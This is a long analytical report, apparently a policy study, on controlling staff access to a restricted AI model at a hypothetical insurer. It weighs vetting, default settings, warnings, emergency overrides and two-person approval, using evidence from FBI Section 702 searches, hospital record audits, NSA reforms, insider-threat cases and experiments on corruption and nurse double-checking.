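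Reuters reported that month, citing two former employees, that more than 1,000 Twitter staff and contractors had been able to use such tools earlier in the year. If a convincing call fools one person in 50, a caller who phoned 1,000 people would get about 20 passwords, while one who phoned a unit of eight would have a 15% chance of getting any. The eight could also have special training and a rule never to log in at a stranger's request.

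Twitter later explained that some of the first employees the hackers fooled had no access to the account tools. The hackers used those employees' logins to look around inside the company and learn whom to call next. At the insurer, a thief who stole a claims clerk's password could probably find the names of the eight attackers in the staff directory within hours.

The number of people with access wasn't Twitter's only weakness. The regulator found inadequate access controls and monitoring, and the company had no chief information security officer at the time. Phishing-resistant login, which Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, would probably have stopped the fake login page from working even with 1,000 people on the access list, because it won't complete a login for the wrong website. The case therefore supports better security controls at least as strongly as it supports limiting access.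 It also involved outsiders exploiting employees' access, and none of the four employees seems to have meant any harm.

### A trusted specialist: the anthrax letters of 2001

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and seven buildings on Capitol Hill. US investigators eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons.

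The case against Ivins never reached a court, because he died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI's genetic tests had linked the spores to a flask in his keeping. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the tests in 2011 and found them consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. This doesn't clear Ivins, because investigators also relied on other evidence, but it makes the case weaker than people often assume. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *How governments and companies can prevent next insider attack*, Bunn and Sagan call him the probable culprit.

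If investigators were right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, a gatekeeping unit would not have stopped him. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine and was the sort of person a laboratory would choose for such a unit. Bunn and Sagan think he probably didn't intend to kill anyone, and that he wanted to raise the profile of his research, attract money for biodefence and impress a colleague. A search for terrorist sympathies would have found none, even though the letters praised Allah.

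Bunn and Sagan mention an allegation about Oleg Savchuk, who worked with computers at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania. He allegedly put a virus into the plant's control system to show that security needed improving, and hoped for a reward. That supposed motive should worry an employer of professional attackers. A member of the insurer's red team might feel the same way if he had warned about the payment system for two years, been ignored, and now had a model he could use to prove his point in an afternoon.

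Two famous cases are too few to show how common each kind of misuse is, but a gate would have helped against one and been almost useless against the other. They also show that incidents need to be weighed by severity as well as counted. An insurer could reasonably accept 20 incidents of employees emailing files home to avoid one case like Ivins's.

### How well vetting works

If the unit's members are the greater risk, the insurer has to rely on choosing them well. Bunn and Sagan's study is discouraging about this. It draws ten lessons from a 2011 workshop and from failures at intelligence agencies, banks, armies, nuclear sites and elsewhere. Most of the lessons are assumptions that managers shouldn't make, the first being that serious insiders exist only in other organizations. Elite groups are especially prone to this belief because they talk so much about their own loyalty. Casinos and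 diamond mines, by contrast, expect some of their staff to steal.

Background checks, they argue, fail for two reasons. The checks can miss things, as when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. People also change, as when Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 after working for many years at a Russian nuclear plant.

Even someone who never changes can give in to threats. Only two managers together could open the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast. In 2004, thieves took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of involvement in the robbery, but a court acquitted him.) Blackmail works in a similar way. One of Verizon's contributors, whose software runs on almost 270,000 work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work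 computer to view seriously compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. Unusually, this figure has a proper denominator. At the insurer, the same rate would mean about ten people, though most of them would presumably never be blackmailed.

In a team of eight, somebody will probably notice when a colleague becomes a risk, but the organization may not act on it. In the CERT sabotage cases, 97% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried supervisors or coworkers before they attacked, and the organizations had ignored the behaviour.

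Bunn and Sagan's main example of an organization failing to act on warning signs is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, yet his official reviews were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of people with his skills, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to move to another base, where other officers would be responsible for him.

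A small unit faces milder forms of the same pressures. If one of the insurer's eight attackers starts drinking heavily and talking about revenge, reporting him means losing an eighth of the team and perhaps a friend. His colleagues may also trust him because they like him, which Bunn and Sagan call the halo effect. The head of security would have to make reporting easy and show that it leads to help more often than to dismissal. Bunn and Sagan add that treating staff decently is a fairly inexpensive way to reduce grievances.

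People can ignore automated warnings just as they ignore human ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and hammered for some time on a building full of weapons-grade uranium. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. This is a concern for proposals to allow broad access, which depend on somebody reading the prompts that the software flags.

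Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security methods have limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of who will become a threat. They add that most known insiders became threats after they joined. INSA's *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020), from an American association for the intelligence industry, concludes that employers should keep evaluating people, because a check at hiring or every few years isn't enough.

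When few employees misuse their access, vetting can catch most of them and still flag mostly honest people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of the insurer's 5,000 employees will one day seriously misuse their access. A background check flags four of them, but it also flags 5% of honest employees, or about 250 people. More than 98% of the people flagged are then honest, so the insurer could hardly dismiss everyone flagged.

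An organization that is only filling a unit of eight doesn't have to dismiss anyone the check flags. It can choose from everyone else, of whom about 1 in 4,700 will misuse their access, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. This is the best argument for vetting a small group, and it holds even when the check is crude. But if four of the five future misusers haven't done anything wrong yet, the check can catch only one of them. The risk among those who pass is then about 1 in 1,200, hardly better than choosing at random.

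Some insiders are hostile from the first day, and ordinary hiring can miss them. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, while local accomplices hosted their laptops. Verizon estimates they have used about 15,000 identities, at three to five per worker, which suggests a few thousand people. Some employers discovered that the impostor was one of their best new recruits. Most of the known activity was aimed at collecting wages, and Verizon couldn't confirm suggestions that these workers also gave government hackers access.

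However, they mainly sought programming jobs, so an impostor at the insurer would more likely be among the 600 programmers than among the eight attackers, whom the head of security has met. In this case the gate works as its supporters say, although meeting the programmers in person before giving them access might work about as well.

### Known misuse of restricted AI models

No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve an employee of an approved organization deliberately misusing a restricted AI model. The closest case is a Discord group that gained access to Mythos partly through a member's job at an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't attack anyone.

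There is better evidence about misuse of AI in general. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had caught seeking help with malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. It rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. Verizon doesn't report how many were using an employer's account, and the period ended before Anthropic gave the first companies access to Mythos in April.

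Carelessness with ordinary AI tools, by contrast, is common. Of the people who used AI platforms on company devices, 67% did so through accounts that didn't belong to the company. In data from leak-detection software, such unsanctioned use had become the third most common non-malicious act by insiders, four times as frequent as a year earlier. They uploaded source code more often than any other material. The companies that supply such data tend to sell the software that collects it. Pasting code into a chatbot is also very different from asking one for an attack, but a programmer who does the first may be just as careless about where she saves a working exploit.

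The absence of known cases with restricted models is weak evidence that employees can be trusted with them. Companies rarely publicize misuse by their own staff, and wide access to these models is only months old. Even if 10,000 people had had access for half a year (5,000 person-years) and none had misused it, even secretly, a standard statistical rule shows that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,700, which is six times the rate in the earlier example.

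## What happened when organizations tightened broad access

The closest evidence on tightening broad access comes from the FBI and hospitals, where many employees could look up private information themselves and some employers later added limits or warnings. Rule-breaking fell steeply at the FBI and in one hospital's trial, without either organization handing all the work to a small unit.

### The FBI's searches of intercepted messages

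Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. If one of those foreigners emails someone in Ohio, the government gets the Ohioan's replies too. The FBI receives messages from only the 3 to 4% of surveilled people who are relevant to its own national security investigations. Its staff can search those messages for a name, phone number or email address, including an American's.

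*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, reports that most and perhaps all FBI field offices have staff who run these searches, as do several headquarters units. They include agents, analysts and IT staff. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people ran searches in the year from April 2024. It is unclear how many did so before the reforms, and therefore whether the number has fallen.

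To be legal, a search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and be narrow enough not to pull in much else. For several years, Justice Department reviewers found few serious problems, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rule. The violations reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

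The FBI's software made such mistakes easy. A batch tool let an employee run thousands of searches under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The systems also included messages intercepted under Section 702 in every search unless the user opted out, so an agent checking a name in several databases could search those messages without knowing it. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff wouldn't miss a threat.

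### What the FBI changed

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the search rules each year, found that the FBI's practice violated both the law and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by making staff justify a search about an American before reading the results. But staff could pick the justification from a drop-down menu, and the violations continued.

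The FBI made its main changes in 2021 and 2022:

- In June and August 2021, it reversed the default in its two main search systems, so staff had to opt in to search Section 702 messages.
- In June 2021, it began requiring an FBI lawyer to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.
- In autumn 2021, it replaced the menu with a blank box, where staff had to write the facts that justified a search about an American.
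- In March 2022, it began requiring the deputy director's approval for searches about politicians and journalists, and a lawyer's approval for searches about religious figures.

The FBI also issued new guidance and made annual training compulsory. In 2023 it extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to batches of any size, set penalties for negligent searches, and removed Section 702 messages from one of the two systems. It also required staff to write their justification before searching, because some had found ways to read the results without entering one. A law passed in April 2024 then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit each search afterwards. The FBI lets only lawyers give this approval.

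### Fewer searches, and a smaller share of them improper

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes the number of searches each year, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
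| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

These counts don't show how many Americans the FBI searched for. Since the report for 2022, repeated searches for the same email address have counted as one, but a person with three email addresses can still count three times. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, all 50 searches count. ODNI seems to have removed duplicates from the 2021 total as well, because older figures for the two halves of that year add up to a higher number, about 3.4 million.

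It is also misleading to measure the fall from 2021. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the federal watchdog's staff, notes that searches fell by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021, after the FBI reversed the default. But almost all the searches in the first half came from a few enormous batches that one employee ran to find possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. The surveillance court wrote in April 2022 that the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for a steep fall between two three-month periods of 2021. That seems too strong, since the FBI had also started requiring lawyers to approve large batches that summer. Comparing 2020 with 2022 avoids the spike and gives a fall of 86%. The new default probably explains a good part of that fall, because it stopped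 searches that nobody had meant to run.

The FBI ran fewer searches and a smaller share of them were improper, which suggests that staff also searched more carefully. Applying the 2022 improper share of 3.1% to that year's 119,383 searches gives about 3,700 improper ones. After the 2024 law, 68 of 9,089 audited searches about Americans (0.75%) failed the legal standard, which suggests about 41 improper searches in 2024, a 90-fold fall. Most of the improvement came from staff searching less, since the number of searches fell about 22-fold and the improper share about fourfold.

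This estimate is rough because the reviewers changed their methods. Before the 2024 law, they sampled searches from 20 or 30 field offices over short periods, and one person could distort the result. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the overall violation rate was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. Since the law, the reviewers have checked every search that staff mark as being about an American.

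The remaining failures were mostly minor. Of the 68, 37 were typing errors, which count because the FBI has no reason to look up whoever owns the misspelled address. In another 13 cases, the employee searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved, usually by forgetting to apply a filter. The other 18 searches lacked enough facts to justify them. A further 59 searches met the legal standard but broke a procedure, usually because the employee hadn't got approval. Overall, 98.6% of the audited searches were fully compliant. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, puts the rate since the law at 98.9%.

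The audits can still miss violations, because they rely on staff to label their searches correctly. When reviewers sampled 10,667 searches that staff had marked as not about Americans, they found 64 that were. One employee had mislabelled a search on purpose to read the results without writing a justification. In 2024 reviewers also noticed a filter that let staff pick out particular people's messages from their results. They decided that using it counted as a new search, but the system had not recorded its use. Most of these searches were probably proper, since they only narrowed earlier ones. The insurer could make the same mistake if it logged what programmers type into a chat window but not what they send through a coding tool.

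### What the limits may have cost

The number of searches fell by another 90% between 2023 and 2024. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they worried staff were skipping searches they should run and might miss a threat. They blamed long forms, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some staff call "FISA jail". Their account is secondhand, because no one interviewed who runs searches admitted to being reluctant. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says some staff may be reading the messages by hand instead, which would be slow and could expose more of other people's messages than a narrow search would.

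No one has systematically studied why searches fell so much. Some of the lost searches were surely worthless, and many searches return nothing. But a count of improper searches can't measure the harm from a proper search that an agent decided not to run.

The fear of punishment seems out of proportion to the risk. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI judged more than 800 cases under its new penalties, found six employees negligent, and referred one other for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. Staff may not know how lenient the process is. The government's fact sheet states that anyone involved in a violation loses access immediately, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that suspension wasn't automatic.

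These cases also suggest that most of the rule-breaking was careless. They are weaker evidence about skilled insiders, because an employee who misuses the system with a plausible excuse might not be among the 800.

Staff may become somewhat less cautious over time. Searches about Americans rose by a third in 2025, and searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures rose from 227 to 839. The FBI thinks this was mainly because it needed more such searches and staff knew the rules better. Approval for the most sensitive searches could still take weeks or months. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, rejected a few requests, but the FBI doesn't record refusals, so it can't show whether he stopped bad searches or merely embarrassing ones.

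The FBI uses mediated access for one kind of search. The 2024 law bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must find for court cases. When an exception applies, a lawyer must approve the search, and technical staff run it and give the results to the requester. The FBI ran 1,081 such searches for court cases in the year to November 2025, up from 113 the year before, so the arrangement can handle a large rise in requests. The government has reported no improper ones since the law took effect. But the same law banned most searches of this kind, so the technicians may have contributed little to that record.

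### A warning by email

A hospital trial offers better evidence of cause and effect, because some staff got no warning. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre whose software flagged staff for opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The software flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018. The hospital randomly chose 219 of them and emailed them the night they were flagged, saying that they had opened a record without a known work reason and that this violated the patient's privacy. It didn't email the other 225, and it disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

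Four of the 219 warned employees (2%) committed another violation before the end of July, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no warning (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as before. Many of these people may have been checking on a relative or a colleague.

This supports broad access, because everyone kept direct access and a simple warning stopped nearly all repeat offenses. Similarly, if a programmer asked the model to test a system she didn't work on, the insurer could email her that evening to ask why.

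The effect looks smaller when the first violation is included. Among employees who had been caught, those who were warned averaged 1.02 violations each and the others averaged 2.45, so the warning cut total violations by about 58%. It can't prevent harm from the first violation. Word of the emails might discourage other staff from committing a first violation, but the trial didn't test that.

The trial has other limits. It covered one hospital for seven months, and people who snoop on acquaintances are probably easier to deter than thieves. Warned employees also learned that their access was monitored, and might have asked a friend to open the record instead. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but describes a random selection, and its methods section mentions a test of hospitals'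 Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study. These errors are careless, but the gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Breaking the glass

Many hospitals also let staff override restrictions in an emergency. If a patient arrives unconscious, a doctor without access to his record can open it immediately by declaring that she needs it. The system records what she does so that somebody can check later. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the pane in front of a fire alarm.

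An override like this could solve the insurer's Friday-night problem. A programmer who learns of a critical flaw after the gatekeeping unit has gone home could give herself an hour with the restricted model, and the unit would review her prompts on Monday. But people may use the override whenever the normal route is slow.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by overriding the ordinary permissions and authorizing themselves. About 12,300 people, roughly 45% of the system's users, had done this. The ordinary permissions may have been too narrow for hospitals, where patients move between wards and doctors cover for each other, so the overrides don't necessarily mean that staff were snooping. But if half of all records involve an override, an override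 is no longer a useful sign of misuse, and nobody could properly investigate 50,000 of them. The figures also don't show whether misuse rose or fell when the hospitals introduced the override.

Overrides can stay rare. The FBI lets staff run a batch of searches without prior approval in an emergency, and between March 2022 and May 2025 they did so three times, compared with 243 approved batches. FBI analysts presumably face fewer sudden emergencies than doctors, and they know that an auditor will read every batch. Overrides at the insurer could be similarly rare if its ordinary queue were fast enough and someone read the prompts on Monday. If the unit gets 40 requests a day and programmers override the queue for 20 of them, the unit can only review those 20 after it is too late to refuse them.

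### What before-and-after figures can't show

The hospital trial shows how easily a comparison over time can mislead. If the hospital had warned all 444 employees, about 98% would probably have stopped, and the hospital might have attributed that entirely to the email. But 60% of the unwarned employees didn't repeat the violation either, so the email can account for only the difference of about 38 percentage points.

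The FBI had no comparison group of staff who weren't warned. It changed its default, forms, training, approvals and penalties within about three years, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General didn't try to measure the effect of each change. FBI staff also knew about the court's rulings and the anger in Congress. An agent who had read about the search for 19,000 campaign donors might have become more careful even without the FBI's changes.

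Organizations also tend to tighten access after an unusually bad year. If part of that year was bad luck, the next one will probably look better whatever they do. The FBI's 2021 total is an extreme example. One employee's batches accounted for most of it, so any reform that summer would have seemed very effective.

Some of the FBI's evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of totals. Accidental searches mostly disappeared after the FBI changed the default to prevent them. The FBI also required lawyers to approve batches, to prevent mistakes that spread through thousands of searches. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper batch searches from 2019 to 2021, but they found almost none after the rule covered all batches. Lower use might explain the early drop, since the number of batches fell from 51 in spring 2022 to none in the winter of 2023–24. It can't easily explain why reviewers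 still found few violations when the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

Since June 2023, at least one medium-sized FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners. Staff there told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the work was manageable and that they liked having a record to protect them. The FBI could compare that office's violations with those of similar offices, before and after June 2023, to help separate the rule's effect from that of other changes at the time.

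The insurer could plan such a comparison from the start by introducing a gatekeeping unit in half its programming teams. If improper prompts then fell from 50 a month to 20 in the teams with the unit, and from 50 to 35 in the others, the unit would account for about 15 of the 30-prompt drop. The other 15 would probably have disappeared anyway, perhaps because of training that everyone received.

### Rule-breaking and harm

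The FBI and hospital figures count broken rules, not harm. In the FBI's figures, a typing error and a search for a member of Congress each count as one improper search. In the hospital trial, a nurse who checks her sister's test results counts the same as one who sells a celebrity's diagnosis. One successful misuse of a restricted AI model could do more damage than thousands of improper record views, as the anthrax letters did.

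Suppose that each year the insurer's staff make 1,000 careless mistakes with the model, costing $1,000 each, and there is a 5% chance that someone deliberately causes a $50 million disaster. The expected annual loss is $1 million from carelessness and $2.5 million from the disaster. If a new form prevents 99% of the mistakes but doesn't stop the attacker, violations fall by about 99% but the expected loss falls by only about 28%. These numbers are invented, but the FBI's reforms could have had a similar effect, because they dealt mostly with people who were confused or in a hurry.

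Carelessness can be disastrous too, for instance if a programmer aims a working attack at the wrong company's server. The FBI's experience is most useful for preventing such accidents. Its change of default, which works much like the Daybreak switch in Codex, would be one of the easiest reforms to copy. The insurer could also add a box where programmers must name the system they are about to test, and check the answer against a list of systems the insurer owns.

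## Whether a second person's approval prevents misuse

It is hard to tell how much lawyers' approval contributed to the fall in the FBI's improper searches. Experiments and hospital studies test the effect of a second person more directly, and the results are mostly disappointing. The second person often joins in, gives way, or approves without really looking, but does better with nothing to gain and enough knowledge to judge what they see.

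### Presence, approval and review

A second person can be there during the action, approve it beforehand, or review it afterwards.

US nuclear forces use the strictest version, which requires the second person to be present. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a land-based missile, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

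Banks use all three versions. Two employees may each know half of a vault's combination, so neither can open it alone. For large transfers, one employee usually enters the payment and another releases it. Many banks also make staff take two consecutive weeks off each year, because some frauds need daily attention to stay hidden and a colleague covering the work may notice them.

Some laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens don't let scientists work alone in the containment rooms. The usual reason is safety, since a colleague can help someone who faints or tears a glove, but a second person also makes theft harder. Investigators found that Bruce Ivins, whom they blamed for the anthrax letters, had spent many late nights alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. A companion might have deterred him, but growing anthrax was part of his job, so the companion would have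 needed to know which experiments he was supposed to be running to recognize misuse.

Having a second person present takes up two people's time for the whole task, but the second person can stop it halfway. Prior approval takes less time but covers only what the requester chose to describe. Later review can't stop the first misuse, though expecting a review may deter people.

### The NSA's rule after Snowden

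The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents in 2012 and 2013. Snowden was a system administrator, someone who runs an organization's computers. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in certain areas, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors.

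Alexander promised a "two-man rule" within days. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes a news report that described it as a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes another report, in which Alexander later gave more detail. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only teams of two could enter the locked server rooms. Alexander warned that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

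Three years later, in August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors visited four sites and saw unlocked server racks at three of them. Unlocked racks weaken the two-person rule because two people can enter a large room together and then lose sight of each other. The NSA had told Congress a year earlier that it had completed 34 of its 40 post-Snowden reforms.

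Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general was still finding data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General listed the same problem in its report for the six months to March 2022, nearly nine years after the Snowden leaks.

These public reports don't show how many sites had the problem, or that anyone took advantage of it. But the NSA had a stronger motive to apply the rule than almost any employer has, and still found applying it much harder than announcing it. The insurer would have an easier job, because it needs the rule for only one model and can build it into the software that controls access.

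### The arithmetic of a second signature

Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 would misuse the restricted model if given the chance. If every use needs two people, and one person's honesty is independent of the other's, both will be corrupt in one case in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This makes the two-person rule look very effective, but it assumes that an honest approver always stops a corrupt requester.

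Now suppose the approver is busy and approves 90% of requests without reading them. A corrupt requester succeeds if the approver doesn't read the request, or reads it but is also corrupt. His chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 90%. The rule has reduced the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,111, a reduction of only about a tenth.

An honest approver may also read a bad request and let it through, perhaps because the requester talks him round. Let *p* be the chance that the requester is corrupt, *r* the share of requests that the approver doesn't read, and *c* the chance that he goes along with a bad request he has read. The remaining risk is

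*p* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*]

| The approver | Remaining risk | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, and goes along only if corrupt (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Reads everything, but gives way half the time | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| Reads half, and goes along only if corrupt | about 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| Reads a tenth, and goes along only if corrupt | about 1 in 1,111 | 10% |
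| Reads a tenth, and gives way half the time | about 1 in 1,053 | 5% |

The approver's honesty matters only in the top row. In the other rows, even a perfectly honest approver would hardly change the risk, because he doesn't read what he approves or can't refuse it. So vetting approvers is a waste of money unless the insurer also makes sure that they read what they approve and can refuse it.

The expression in square brackets is the share of malicious requests that get approved. That share was 10% in the earlier comparison of the gatekeeping unit with automated checks, but it is much higher for an approver who reads only a tenth of requests.

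The average approver's error rate also understates the risk of misuse if requesters can choose their approver. Suppose nine of the insurer's ten approvers read everything and the tenth reads nothing. The average approver misses 10% of bad requests, but a corrupt programmer will soon learn which approver reads nothing and send bad requests to that person.

### When the second person joins in

Anti-corruption bodies widely recommend the two-person rule, which Europeans often call the *four-eyes principle*. Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

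Participants played a game about money, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could turn the bribe down, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders. Each group stayed together for ten rounds.

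In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed again, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the deal failed, so each official had a veto.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If each of the two had independently had the same 25% chance of agreeing, about 6% would have succeeded.

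The vetoes were weak. When two officials began by disagreeing about whether to return the favour, the deal still went through 73% of the time if each received the full bribe, and 53% of the time if they split it. Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements, of which more than half were about getting more money from the briber over time and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others.

This failure is collusion, but many of the colluders had at first opposed the misuse. The corrupt person often needed only a brief exchange to persuade them, whereas a two-person rule relies on his having to find someone else who is already corrupt.

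The insurer shouldn't expect results this bad, because both officials in the experiment profited from the deal, while an approver usually gains nothing from a colleague's crime. The game also represented the risk of punishment by at most a small fixed cost, and the experiment had only 28 pairs of officials. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes rule to the people paying the bribe rather than the officials. The rule made no difference when the game was played once and reduced bribes when it was repeated, so requiring a second person doesn't always make corruption worse.

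People can also collude without talking. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private for 20 rounds. One player rolled and reported a number. The other saw the report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise they earned nothing.

Pairs of players who each rolled a die and reported the result claimed a match 81.5% of the time, though honest reports would match about 17% of the time. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone claimed a match 55% of the time, so having a partner made people lie more. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which has essentially no chance of happening honestly. When the first player claimed a six every time, the second player always matched it.

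Matches fell a lot, to about 42%, when the second player earned a flat €1 whatever happened, though that was still well above the honest rate. The game doesn't directly test an approver, because the second player was a partner and couldn't see the other's die. But the effect of pay probably carries over to approvers. If the insurer's head of testing gets a bonus for the number of tests completed, somebody else should approve the tests.

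A second person seems to prevent misuse better when their job is to expose wrongdoing. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor might detect, report and penalize it, because people believed the monitor would expose them. The insurer's internal auditors resemble this monitor more than a colleague on the same team does.

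### When the second person doesn't look

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Nurses have no reason to collude in giving a child the wrong dose, so hospitals show how a two-person rule can fail when both people are honest.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. When the rules required a second nurse to check a dose, one nearly always did, but rarely independently. Usually the first nurse had already told the second the answer, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" The researchers call this a *primed* check. Errors were no rarer or less serious with primed checks than with checks by one nurse. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every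 1,000 doses.

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020) notes that when nurses chose to double-check without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have asked for a check because something worries them. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so careful nurses may also ask for more of them.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they presumably skipped that step. Double-checking is especially hard in an emergency, but urgent requests are also the ones the insurer's approvers would be most tempted to approve with little scrutiny.

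Both studies mainly show inattentive checking. Diffused responsibility is a different failure, in which each person takes less care because the other is there. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists it among the likely reasons that checks fail, along with junior nurses' reluctance to question a senior colleague. The evidence for these two reasons is mostly qualitative, so it doesn't show how many errors they cause.

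The review also cites observational studies in which nurses did the required check anywhere from about half the time to almost always. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse hindered checks. Some nurses deliberately skipped the check when a drug seemed low-risk or they trusted their colleague. An earlier review that Zhao and colleagues describe found only three good-quality studies of double-checking. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the check.

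Second checks may work better when they cover fewer things. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that second checks during drug preparation caught errors better when staff limited them to high-risk drugs than when they checked everything. A survey can't prove that the limit was the cause, but this is plausible because people who check everything can easily start treating the check as a formality.

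These studies are about accidents, and a malicious request is harder to spot because someone has tried to make it look normal. If trained nurses miss a wrong dose that nobody is hiding, the insurer's approvers will probably miss some well-disguised attacks.

### Choosing what to approve in AI work

The insurer could require a second person's approval for a project, a session with the model, a single prompt, or the release of an output. The table shows how much work each option would take if the 600 programmers started 40 projects a day in total, and each programmer had two sessions and sent 50 prompts a day. All the numbers are invented.

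| What needs approval | Approvals a day | Time for each | Full-time approvers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 40 | 10 minutes | 1 | The approver doesn't see what the programmer types later |
| Session | 1,200 | 5 minutes | 13 | The purpose can change halfway through |
| Prompt | 30,000 | 1 minute | 63 | One prompt seldom shows what it is for |
| Output | 40 | 20 minutes | 2 | It is useless if the requester has already seen the output |

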